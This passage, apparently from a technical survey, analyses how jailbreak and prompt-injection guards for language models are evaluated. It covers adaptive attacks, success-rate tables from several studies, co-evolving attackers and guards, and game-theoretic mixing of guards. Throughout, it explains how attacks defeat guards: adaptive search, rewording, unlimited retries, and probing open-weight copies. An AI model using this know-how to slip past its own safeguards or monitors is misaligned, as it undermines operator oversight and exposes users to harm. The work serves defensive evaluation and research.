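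lowest row maximum ≥ highest column minimum,

so moving second never hurts the attacker.

The operator can recover some of the difference by hiding which guard is running. If the operator picks A with probability q and B otherwise, suffixes get through 45 − 40q percent of the time and conversations 10 + 50q percent. At q = 7/18 both rates are about 29%, so an attacker who can't tell which guard was picked gains nothing by choosing one attack over the other. But if the attacker can make two independent tries against the chosen guard, one with each attack, at least one gets through about 55% of the time at the same q.

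### Why replayed prompts give only a lower bound

A column of replayed prompts leaves out the attacker's second move. For each request i, let 𝒫ᵢ be the set of prompts that an attacker could submit, and let S(P) be 1 if prompt P succeeds against a given guard and 0 if it fails. Over n requests,

worst-case ASR = (1/n) Σ max S(P), with the maximum over all P in 𝒫ᵢ

replayed ASR = (1/n) Σ S(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the saved prompt for request i. Since Pᵢ is itself in 𝒫ᵢ, S(Pᵢ) can't exceed the maximum, and the replayed ASR can't exceed the worst-case ASR. Chao and colleagues made this point about attacks carried over from undefended models. JailbreakBench therefore standardises how researchers evaluate defences but not how they implement attacks, because a proper attack may have to differ from one defence to the next.

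The bound does not show how large the gap is. A guard with a replayed ASR of 3% could have a worst case of 5% or 95%, and the gap can differ between guards, so ranking them by a replayed column can put them in the wrong order. The highest cell in a guard's row is a better bound. With JailbreakBench's perplexity filter, GCG succeeded only 3% of the time on Vicuna, but the filter's worst case is at least 90%, because the human-written template succeeded at that rate.

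An adaptive attack also gives a lower bound, because no search covers every prompt, but the bound is usually tighter. Both bounds assume accurate scoring and ignore sampling error.

### Seven attacks on two guards

*DARWIN* used seven automated attacks, including the four that Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard faced. Each attack had up to 60 tries at each HarmBench request, with no target model involved. LSA and MAGIC come from earlier projects that trained an attacker and a defender together, while *DARWIN* introduces DARWIN-Attack.

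| Attack | ASR, Qwen3Guard | Average tries | ASR, YuFeng-XGuard | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 58.7% | 42.2 | 44.2% | 50.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 64.5% | 35.7 | 51.7% | 46.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 79.2% | 25.0 | 64.7% | 38.7 |
| LSA | 81.5% | 20.4 | 73.5% | 32.7 |
| MAGIC | 82.5% | 17.3 | 80.5% | 27.3 |
| MAJIC | 84.2% | 15.7 | 82.7% | 25.3 |
| DARWIN-Attack | 99.7% | 2.7 | 99.2% | 3.7 |

Qwen3Guard's recall on the same requests without a disguise is 98.2%. Both results come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, with the same rules for reading its verdicts, so they are directly comparable. The percentages are consistent with a test of 400 requests, in which case the guard missed 7 plain requests, while the weakest attack got 235 past it and the strongest 399. The guard's high recall on plain requests therefore gave almost no indication of how it would do against an attacker who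 could respond to it. The results on AdvBench are similar, with ASRs from 55.1% to 98.8% against Qwen3Guard and from 41.7% to 96.7% against YuFeng-XGuard.

An adaptive attack can exploit the judge as well as the guard. If the judge wrongly accepts a prompt that has lost its harmful intent, the search stops and records a success. *DARWIN*'s searches used GPT-4o as the judge. When the developers regraded the saved prompts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, no ASR against either guard on HarmBench changed by more than 1.3 points. Gemini wasn't used in the searches, so the attacks probably weren't succeeding through quirks of GPT-4o, although the two models could share some errors.

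The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the weakness of the guards. The DARWIN-Attack paper ran all seven attacks, including its own, and used default settings for the other six, which might do better with tuning. But even at those settings, each of the six gets more than half of the requests past Qwen3Guard.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Two guards are a small sample, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, but in the new tests the ASR was above 90% for most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a chat model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

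Only four of the 12 are separate detectors, and all four look for prompt injections rather than harmful subjects. The results are therefore not a direct test of guards like Llama Guard 3. Nasr and colleagues ran these detectors on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the agent benchmark. They first used the benchmark's fixed attack, then an automated search that received the detector's score and verdict and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the ASRs with two of the agents:

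| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| protectai-v2 | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so that column can't be used to compare the detectors. In the adaptive column, PIGuard and Model Armor differ from the rest, and Prompt Guard has the same ASR as no detector. protectai-v2 has a higher ASR than no detector, but the difference is small for 80 scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues excluded some tasks for that row.

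PIGuard had a lower ASR, but Gemini also completed far fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it: 39%, compared with 72% with Prompt Guard and 74% with no detector. Many of the successful injections neither looked harmful nor openly contradicted the user, so a detector could catch them only by flagging more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences, partly because they tested each defence with a different procedure.

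Layered guards can still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with guards on both input and output. On one set of harmful requests, existing attacks had an ASR of 0%, but an attack designed for such pipelines had an ASR of 71%.

An attack can also receive a guard's feedback without having been designed for that guard. *SelfGrader* (2026) introduces a detector based on the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens, and tests it against TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, all of which receive the guard's feedback. The developers report that its performance stayed stable. Prompt Guard let through 93% of the TAP prompts, close to the 94% in Wang and colleagues' table. These tests are better evidence than a replay would be, but all three attacks are general-purpose, and someone who studied how SelfGrader works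 might find a weakness that they don't.

People can find weaknesses that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test an automated search. At least one person succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, the search ran only once per scenario, while many people worked on each.

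### What favours the defender

An attacker's prompt has to get past the guard and also work on the target model. In *DARWIN*'s tests, TAP got 58.7% of requests past Qwen3Guard, but it drew harmful help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 1.5% of requests, even with no guard in place. TAP would therefore be a minor threat to a service that used Qwen3Guard with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

DARWIN-Attack's success rate against the same pair is less clear. It succeeded on 99.7% of requests against Qwen3Guard and 78.2% against Claude. If the same prompts had produced both figures, at least 77.9% of requests would have succeeded against both. But the search adapted its prompts to the guard in one test and to Claude in the other, so the prompts that passed the guard may differ from those that worked on Claude. The success rate against the two together could be much lower, and only a test of the whole system would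 measure it.

An operator can also hide details of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's prompt and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time without it. Hiding a guard's threshold may have a larger or smaller effect, since the detectors in the table above all returned their scores to the attacker.

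Rate limits and account bans reduce the number of tries. Although *DARWIN* set the limit at 60, the average number of tries puts bounds on what a limit of ten would have done. A request on which the attack failed counts as 60 tries. If p is the share of requests that succeeded within ten tries, then

p + 11(1 − p) ≤ average tries ≤ 10p + 60(1 − p).

For TAP, the weakest attack, the average of 42.2 against Qwen3Guard means that p is at most 36%, so a limit of ten would have cut its ASR of 58.7% by at least 23 points. For DARWIN-Attack, the strongest, the average of 2.7 means that p is at least 83%, so the same limit would have had very little effect.

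These limits also don't affect attempts that the operator never receives. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 have public weights, so an attacker who knows that a service uses one of them could test prompts on a private copy. The attacker still wouldn't know the operator's threshold or any further training the guard had received, and would have to use the service to see how the target model responds.

Monitoring across attempts could help even when each request takes few attempts. At 2.7 attempts per request, DARWIN-Attack made roughly 1,080 attempts to get 399 requests past Qwen3Guard, so about 680 failed. A guard that evaluates each prompt separately doesn't use these earlier failures. A system that counted an account's blocked prompts, or linked similar queries as AdvGuard does, could intervene long before the attack finished. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts.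 Neither *DARWIN* nor Nasr and colleagues simulated bans or this kind of monitoring, so their ASRs don't show how much these measures would help.

The defender can also update the guard after an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without retraining a model. On the input side, the system first compares a prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. If there is no close match, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of published attack strategies. An output guard then checks the reply, and if it catches an attack that the input side missed, the system adds that prompt to the store. When the store started empty, detection on the input side rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

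The improvement came quickly for attacks built on fixed templates, because one stored example resembles the next attack. It was much weaker for TAP and PAIR, whose prompts vary more. The system also learns only from attacks that the output guard catches. Chang and colleagues tested the full system on prompts that had drawn unsafe replies from the target model. The output guard caught only 15.9% of those that the input side had missed, so about five in six of these misses would never have entered the store.

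### An adaptation that weakened the attack

Chang and colleagues also report a case in which adapting to a defence made the attack less successful. They started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open chat model, and had a language model replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. They stopped rewriting a prompt once it no longer resembled the stored jailbreaks closely enough to trigger the first stage.

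| Prompts | Passed the first stage | Passed the whole input side | Jailbroke the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 16.1% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Rewording reduced success at two later points. The second stage caught most of the reworded prompts that got past the first. About 42% of those that passed the whole input side worked on the target model, compared with about 71% of the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less like known jailbreaks may also remove what makes it effective. If so, a layered defence has an advantage, because the same prompt must get past every stage and still work on the target model.

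However, the search adapted only to the first stage's similarity score. It got no feedback from the second stage, the output guard or the target model, and it stopped as soon as the score was low enough, whether or not the prompt still worked. An attacker who wanted harmful help would continue searching, and would also use any original prompt that already succeeded. Someone who tried both the original and the reworded version of every prompt would succeed on between 4.9% and 6.3% of them. The 1.4% success rate therefore shows that this way of rewording is a poor attack, but it does not estimate the system's worst case.

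A second test in the same study gave a less favourable result. Chang and colleagues added five kinds of fixed text to the jailbreaks to try to manipulate the language model on the input side. They describe the system as robust because the added text didn't reliably make it return an "uncertain" verdict. But the most effective kind cut detection from 93.1% to 85.9%, which roughly doubled the share of missed prompts, from 6.9% to 14.1%. They attribute the drop to the added text obscuring the original jailbreak. The text might also have made the prompts less useful to an attacker, but they don't report how many still worked on the target model.

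### What an adaptive cell has to state

The term "adaptive" applies to all of these tests, although they gave attackers very different opportunities. Readers can interpret a table cell for an adaptive attack only if the study states the attacker's access, feedback, budget and stopping rule.

| | *DARWIN*, attacks on guards | Nasr and colleagues, search on detectors | Chang and colleagues, rewording |
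|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to the guard | Queries to the agent and detector | Queries to the first stage |
| Feedback | Guard's verdict and a judge's check on intent | Detector's score and verdict, and the agent's output | Similarity score |
| Budget | 60 queries per request | 800 queries per scenario | 20 rounds per prompt |
| Stopping rule | First success or end of budget | First success or end of budget | Similarity below the threshold, or end of budget |

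Access is what the attacker can use or inspect, and feedback is what the attack uses. An attacker with full access to a guard might run a search that uses only the guard's verdicts, and the resulting ASR would then be weak evidence about the danger of publishing the weights.

The budget should include anything the attack learns from one request and uses on the next. *DARWIN* let all seven attacks carry over what they had learned, and reset it only when the guard or the set of requests changed. Each request was limited to 60 tries, but an attack on the last of 400 requests could draw on thousands of earlier tries. An attacker with only one request would not have that experience. The carried-over learning may partly explain DARWIN-Attack's low average, and running each request from a fresh start would show how much it contributes.

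Without a stopping rule, the denominator of the success rate is unclear. In the competition, Nasr and colleagues divided successful submissions by all submissions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, and each further success raised the rate. Stopping at the first success and counting scenarios instead of submissions would avoid this problem.

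Different readers also need results at different budgets. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware. An operator setting a rate limit needs to know how many queries an attack needs. With Prompt Guard protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than about 21 queries, so a limit of 21 would have cut the ASR from 94% to about 47%.

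## Tables of successive attackers and successive guards

A developer whose guard fails against an adaptive attack can retrain it on the prompts that got through. The attacker can then adapt to the retrained guard, and the developer can retrain it again. Some researchers run both sides of this contest themselves, which they call co-evolution. The two sides train in turns:

1. The attacker searches for prompts that get past the current guard.
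2. The researcher saves a copy of the attacker.
3. The guard trains on the prompts that succeeded, together with harmless ones.
4. The researcher saves a copy of the guard, and the attacker starts work on the new version.

During training, the researcher saves copies, called checkpoints, of one guard and one attacker. After training, the researcher runs every saved attacker against every saved guard. The results form a cross-evaluation matrix with a row for each version of the guard and a column for each version of the attacker.

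### Progress, forgetting and cycling

The results recorded during training don't show whether either side is getting better overall. Suppose each newly trained attacker succeeds on 40% of requests against the current guard, and retraining the guard cuts that attacker's success rate to 5%. The training log is then 40%, 5%, 40%, 5%, 40%. Two very different tables, both invented, fit this log. In the first, both sides make progress:

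| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Guard 2 | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Guard 3 | 2% | 5% | 40% |

Later attackers do better against any given guard, and later guards do better against any given attacker. The diagonal stays at 40% because the two sides improve at the same pace.

In the other table, both sides go round in a circle:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
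|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Guard 2 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Guard 3 | 40% | 5% | 40% |

In cycling, guard 3 has the same weaknesses as guard 1, and attacker 3 returns to the methods of attacker 1. This could happen if the attacker switched from suffix attacks to conversational attacks and back, and the guard lost its defence against one whenever it trained on the other.

Forgetting can also happen on one side only. If the bottom-left cell of the progress table were 40% instead of 2%, guard 3 would have lost what guard 2 had learned about attacker 1, even though the attackers were still improving. A developer who tested each guard only against the newest attacker would miss this.

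As in any other guard table, each row also needs a false positive rate.

The idea of using such tables to train both sides predates language models. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose borrowing it from wargame simulations, where researchers score every attacking strategy against every defending one. A strategy's score combines its results against all its opponents, so it can't do well by exploiting the quirks of a single opponent. They also propose scoring a guard's blocking rate and its rate of false refusals separately.

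Raj and Deb's position paper contains no experiments, and they point out two difficulties. First, a wargame simulator can play a match with little computation, but every match here requires calls to a language model, and the number of matches is the number of attackers times the number of guards. Second, they don't know whether training in turns converges when many attackers and guards evolve at once. Because the method produces strong attackers as well as strong guards, they recommend restricting access to the attackers and publishing how robust the guards are, but not the prompts.

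### Seven attackers and seven guards

The 49-cell table in *DARWIN* pairs each of seven saved versions of the attacker with each of seven saved versions of the guard. The attacker's pool of strategies for disguising requests grew from 50 to 200, and the developers saved both sides each time it had grown by 25. Attack-150 is the attacker with 150 strategies, and Guard-50 is the guard from the stage when the pool had 50.

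Attack-150 succeeded on 84% of HarmBench requests against Guard-50. Later attackers generally had higher attack success rates (ASRs) against earlier guards, and later guards generally resisted earlier attackers better, which is the progress pattern. The guards seem to have kept what they learned from earlier attacks.

Each attacker kept adapting within its cell, so filling the table can take many queries. If HarmBench supplied 400 requests, with up to 60 tries each, the 49 cells would take up to 1.18 million queries.

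The progress pattern is less surprising for the attacker than for the guard. New strategies join the pool without replacing the old ones, so a later attacker still has nearly everything an earlier one had. The guard can forget what it learned earlier, because each round of training changes its weights. Training on plain prompts alongside the disguised ones helps preserve its performance on ordinary inputs.

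Each round of guard training uses 500 examples, 450 harmless and 50 harmful, and half of each kind are disguised. Over all 20 rounds, the guard trained on only 500 disguised harmful prompts.

### Does the attacker need to keep moving?

A simpler approach is to build a strong attacker, collect its prompts once and train the guard on them. *DARWIN* compares this with several other kinds of training, with the same budget and number of examples for each. The table shows average recall over the nine sets of harmful prompts described earlier.

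| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Fixed prompts from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New prompts each round, attacker frozen at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New prompts each round, attacker frozen at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker that ignores the guard's feedback | 91.7% |
| Growing attacker that uses the guard's feedback | 95.0% |

Nearly half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard comes from the fixed prompts. Using a frozen attacker with 200 strategies to make new prompts against the current guard adds 2.9 points, and the full method adds another 2.5. The attacker's growth alone doesn't explain that last gain, since the growing attacker without feedback did slightly worse than the strongest frozen one. Aiming new strategies at the guard's current weaknesses seems to help.

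These gaps are small, though, and the developers list only one random seed for training. The comparison also leaves out false positives.

The results are clearer for the attack families left out of training. The developers applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 AdvBench requests that were also left out of training. They generated the prompts once and tested every guard on the same set.

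| Guard | ASR on held-out families |
|---|---|
| Guard-50 | 54% |
| After training with a fixed pool of 50 strategies | 49% |
| After training with a growing pool, without the guard's feedback | 38% |
| Guard-200, after the full training | 26% |

Further training barely helped against unfamiliar attacks when the pool was fixed, but the ASR fell by more than half with a growing pool and feedback. The prompts share only 100 requests, but that can't easily explain a gap of 23 points between guards that received identical prompts. As with any replay, the 26% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with these families.

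### Training a guard without changing its weights

Man and colleagues trained their agent guard differently. The guard is a general-purpose language model with written instructions and a library of short rules, which they call skills, and training changes only the library. One rule, for example, is to keep blocking an action if it returns in a different form. The attacker has its own library, and after each round a language model revises one side's library based on what succeeded and failed.

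The guard also explains its refusals, which helps an honest user's agent correct a mistake. But an attacker can use the same explanation to decide what to try next, so the rules cover both what to block and what to say when refusing.

The training set had 65 pairs of tasks, each pairing a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same simulated setting. Man and colleagues scored the guards separately on the harmless tasks. Four updates each to the attacker and the guard produced attackers 1 to 4 and guards 1 to 4. Guard 0 is the guard before training. Each attacker had five attempts at a task and could learn from its earlier attempts.

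| Guard | Mean ASR over all attackers | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 0 | 51.0% | 58.1% | Attacker 3 |
| Guard 1 | 36.5% | 63.0% | Attacker 3 |
| Guard 2 | 32.7% | 64.1% | Attacker 3 |
| Guard 3 | 32.7–37.5% | 61.7–64.1% | Attacker 2 |
| Guard 4 | 32.7–37.5% | 61.7–64.1% | Attacker 4 |

This table is in-sample, meaning that both sides trained on the test tasks, so it describes how training went but doesn't estimate how the guards would do on new tasks. Man and colleagues also used it to choose guard 2 for their later tests, because that guard had the lowest mean and worst-case ASR. Its 32.7% is therefore probably a little too low, even as an in-sample figure.

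Nearly all of the guard's improvement came from the first two updates, and the attacker's later gains were also small. Attacker 2 beat attacker 1 by 1.6 points against guard 1, attacker 3 beat attacker 2 by 4.7 points against guard 2, and attacker 4 beat attacker 3 by 1.6 points against guard 3. Each pair of tasks accounts for about 1.5 points, so these are gains of one, three and one pairs.

The guard may also have forgotten some of its earlier training. Attacker 2 had an ASR of 31.2% against guard 2 and at least 39.1% against guard 3, since it was the strongest attacker against guard 3 and attacker 4 reached 39.1% there. Its ASR therefore rose by about 8 points or more after the guard's third update. Eight points is only about five pairs of tasks, and each side trained only once, so the rise could be chance. Testing against only the newest attacker would not have revealed this kind of change.

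### How much the training in turns contributed

On new tasks, the trained guard did much better than the alternatives. Against third-party attackers in FORK-World, the average ASR over three agents was 14.1% with the trained guard, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its language model. It was 55.0% with TS-Guard and 78.4% with no guard, and Llama Guard 3 made little difference.

Most of that reduction doesn't come from training in turns. Man and colleagues tested several versions of their guard on the Qwen agent, using a smaller Qwen model as the guard:

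| Guard | ASR | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, with a fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Trained against an attacker that never improves | 35.8% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
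| Full training | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The untrained guard with explanations cut the ASR from 95.0% to 39.3%, and training lowered it by another 8.2 points. The written instructions and the information the guard receives about the user's request must account for most of the reduction. An untrained guard that gave no explanations had a slightly lower ASR than the fully trained one.

The benefit of training is clearer in the other columns. The agent completed about 10 percentage points more of its tasks under attack, and 7 points more without an attack, with the fully trained guard than with the silent guard. ASR was almost the same for both, and the silent guard would have ranked first in a table with only attack columns.

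Training the guard against only the latest attacker gave an ASR 5.1 points higher than full training did, a difference of about 24 of the 474 scenarios. Each version had a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect a higher ASR if a guard that faces only the newest attacker forgets older ones.

### Choosing opponents with maximin

To avoid this kind of forgetting, Man and colleagues keep all the saved attackers and guards and choose training opponents from the whole collection. They treat the table as a game. Let V(i, j) be the ASR of attacker i against guard j. The attacker's side picks saved attackers with probabilities xᵢ, and the guard's side picks saved guards with probabilities yⱼ, so the expected ASR is

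Σ xᵢ yⱼ V(i, j), summed over all i and j.

The attacker's side chooses the x that maximizes the lowest ASR the guards could force on it, which is called maximin. The guard's side chooses the y that minimizes the highest ASR the attackers could reach. For games like this one, the two values are equal.

Take two guards and two attacks, with these invented bypass rates:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
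| Guard 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Guard 2 | 60% | 20% |

The bypass rate can reach 50% if an operator uses guard 1 alone and 60% with guard 2 alone. Suppose the operator instead hides which guard is running, as in the earlier example, and picks guard 1 with probability q for each query. Attack A then gets through 60 − 50q percent of the time, and attack B 20 + 30q percent of the time. An even mix of guards (q = 1/2) limits the bypass rate to 35% for either attack.

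The attacker's best mix is 3/8 attack A and 5/8 attack B. This mix gets through 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 50 = 35% of the time against guard 1 and 3/8 × 60 + 5/8 × 20 = 35% of the time against guard 2. Neither side can do better by changing its own mix alone.

These probabilities determine which attackers and guards train against each other. The next guard would train on both attacks, but somewhat more on attack B, and the next attacker would train equally against both guards. If the guard trained only on attack B because it was newer, it might end up like guard 2, which is strong against B and weak against A. Man and colleagues also add a small chance of picking any saved opponent, so that none disappears from training. They limit each round to three opponents, which keeps down the costs that Raj and Deb worry about.

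Maximin gives more weight to bad results than the combined scores in Raj and Deb's proposal might. Guard 1's plain average over the two attacks is 30% and guard 2's is 40%, so averaging would favour guard 1. Maximin weights the guards equally because guard 2 covers the attack that guard 1 handles badly.

### Why retries break the guarantee

The 35% cap applies to a single attempt. If the service picks a guard at random for every query and the attacker can retry without limit, the attacker can resend a blocked prompt unchanged until it reaches the other guard. Any prompt that either guard would pass therefore gets through eventually. For attack A, that is between 60% and 70% of prompts, since 10% pass guard 1 and 60% pass guard 2.

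Trying new prompts raises the success rate further. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of working, the attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 99% chance within ten.

The operator could permanently assign each user one guard, which would make resubmitting an unchanged prompt useless. But the attacker could still try both attacks in turn, and if the two tries were independent, at least one would get through 61.5% of the time on average.

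A cap can cover several attempts if each cell measures success over several attempts. Man and colleagues count a success when any of five attempts works, so a cap calculated from their table would hold for five attempts but not for fifty. It would also hold only against the attackers in the table, and it would apply to a random mixture of guards, whereas they deployed guard 2 alone. For a single guard, the corresponding figure is the highest cell in its row, which was 35.9% for guard 2 on the training tasks.

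### Freezing one side

Freezing one side and training the other can also show which side is improving, without a full table. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study prompt injections against agents. The defender is the agent's own language model, retrained to ignore injections, so the results describe training in turns rather than a separate guard.

| Run | ASR at the start | ASR later |
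|---|---|---|
| Both sides train | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Attacks frozen | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Defender frozen | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When both sides trained, the ASR fell, which could mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. In the run with a frozen defender, the attacker more than doubled its ASR, so its search method can find better attacks, and the second explanation is less likely. That run is like reading one row of the table from left to right, while a run in which both sides train follows the diagonal.

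The frozen attacks were the standard ones from AgentDojo. The defender learned to resist nearly all of them within three rounds, so it had little left to learn in the remaining rounds. Its ASR during training was 0%, compared with 3.2% in the run in which both sides trained. But it did worse in the final test on AgentDojo, with an ASR of 9.7%, compared with 4.2% for the defender that had faced a changing attacker. A low ASR during training can therefore mean that the attacks have become too easy.

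A fixed set of attacks is soon exhausted partly because a defence can learn what they look like. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks, keeping each attack's goal but making the harmful action come later and seem to fit the agent's task. The ASR rose from 8.3% to 54.2% with TS-Guard and from 14.6% to 33.3% with PIGuard. Their training therefore rewards the attacker for delayed attacks as well as for success. Without the reward for delay, the ASR against the frozen defender levelled off at about 51% instead of reaching 66.2%.

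### Attackers from outside the table

The attackers in such a table all descend from the same starting point, so a guard can improve steadily against them and still be weak against an attacker that someone else developed.

*DARWIN* tested its attacker on four co-evolved chat models released by the LSA and MAGIC projects and reported an ASR between 92% and 100%. Training in turns had not made those models safe against a different line of attackers. The models had no separate guard, and the result comes from the team that built the attacker, but careful tuning of the comparison probably doesn't explain rates this high.

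Yang and colleagues' defender did better in a similar test. They ran it, without further training, on two outside sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. Its ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and about 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other defences tested. The defender's rates are still low, but higher than its 4.2% on ordinary AgentDojo attacks. AutoDojo and ASPI are built on AgentDojo's tasks, so only the attacks were new to the defender.

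Successive guards can also stop improving while many attacks still succeed. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a guard's rules after each successful jailbreak and checks the new rules on harmless queries. The guard reached a defence success rate of 45% with almost no false positives, so 55% of attacks still succeeded. *RvB* measured success in each round against the attacker's latest prompts, which corresponds to the diagonal of the table. These figures therefore don't show whether the new rules still stopped earlier attacks.

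### A tournament between universities

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a competition among ten university teams selected by Amazon, five to build automated attackers and five to build safe coding assistants. The two sides met in a series of tournaments, where they attacked or defended over several turns of conversation. Amazon gave the teams annotated data during the competition to help them improve their systems.

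According to Amazon's announcement, quoted on the website of the research institute ACTION, the defenders all started from the same 8-billion-parameter coding model. They could add guardrails, retrain the model or fix vulnerabilities in its code. Static analysis software and human experts identified harmful replies, and scores also depended on how varied the attacks were and whether the assistants still wrote working code. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reports that in the first year, a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defending track and one from Purdue won the attacking track.

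*RedTWIZ* (2025), a paper by one attacking team, reports final ASRs of 27.83% in the first tournament, 34.93% in the second and 12.29% in the third. Although the team had kept refining its attacker, its ASR fell in the third tournament, which it attributes to defenders having adapted to known attacks.

That explanation is plausible, but the three numbers can't confirm it because both the attacker and its opponents changed each time, as they do along the diagonal of a table. Running the second tournament's attacker against the third tournament's defenders would separate the two effects. If its ASR also fell to about 12%, the defenders had improved. If it stayed near 35%, the team's changes had made its attacker worse.

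In *ASTRA*, Xu, Shen and colleagues at Purdue report that recent defences, including their own, easily withstood 17 published attacks that the team had reimplemented, while the team's new attacker still succeeded more than half the time in their tests. This fits the progress pattern, in which new defences stop old attacks and new attacks get past those defences. It is only some informal evidence that defenders had improved against older attacks, because it comes from the team's own experiments rather than from tournament matches between saved systems.

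The organisers could produce a full table with moderate effort. If each attacker met each defender, a tournament would have 25 pairings, and three tournaments would have 75. If the organisers saved all 15 attackers and all 15 defenders and ran every combination, there would be 225 pairings. Unlike the tables in *DARWIN* and *FORK*, this table would have five independent lines of development on each side, so it could show whether a defender had improved in general or only against opponents like those it had already met.

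Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year puts more weight on usefulness. Defending teams are ranked on improvements in coding ability as well as security. Attacking teams must also simulate harmless users, and they are scored partly on how human those users seem and how useful the resulting applications are. These rules make it harder for a defender to win by refusing too much. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March to August 2026, a final in September, and a research paper from each team.

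## Choosing and combining guards from the table

An operator who wants a single guard has to reduce each row of a table to one number. For a guard with recall r₁ to rₖ in k columns, the usual options are

plain mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) ÷ k

weighted mean = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, with weights that add up to 1

worst column = the lowest of r₁ to rₖ.

In a table of bypass rates, the worst column is the highest cell instead.

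Each option suits a different kind of attacker. The plain mean is the guard's overall recall if every column supplies an equal share of the harmful prompts. The weighted mean allows unequal shares, where wⱼ is the share that the operator expects to resemble column j. Both means assume that the shares don't depend on which guard is running. Recall in the worst column is the right number for an attacker who finds out which kind of prompt the guard handles worst and sends only that kind.

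### Three rankings from the same rows

The table below applies all three to the six existing guards in *DARWIN*'s recall table. The weighted mean is for an imaginary operator who expects half of all harmful prompts to resemble HarmBench's and the other half to be spread evenly over the remaining eight columns.

| Guard | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Worst column |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 89.0 | 83.1 | 75.5 (HarmBench) |
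| Qwen3Guard | 84.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 (S-Eval) |
| Nemotron Guard | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.4 (S-Eval) |
| Granite Guardian | 80.7 | 78.0 | 56.0 (S-Eval) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.5 | 81.6 | 31.2 (JailbreakHub) |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 50.3 | 27.2 (S-Eval) |

Qwen3Guard ranks second by plain mean, first by this weighted mean and fourth by its worst column. Llama Guard 3 ranks fifth on two of the measures but third for the operator who expects HarmBench's requests.

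The operator doesn't need to know the mixture exactly. Qwen3Guard beats YuFeng-XGuard only on HarmBench, by 22.7 points, and trails it by an average of 7.6 points over the other eight columns. If HarmBench has weight w and the others share the rest equally, Qwen3Guard is ahead when

22.7w > 7.6(1 − w),

which means when w is above about 25%. An operator who is confident that the share is well under 25% can pick YuFeng-XGuard without estimating it any further.

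Logs are the obvious source of weights, but they are biased in two ways. Attacks that got past the current guard unnoticed are missing from the count, so the kinds of attack it misses get too little weight. The logs also show how attackers behaved against the current guard. If a new guard blocks what used to work, they may switch to other attacks, and the old weights will no longer apply.

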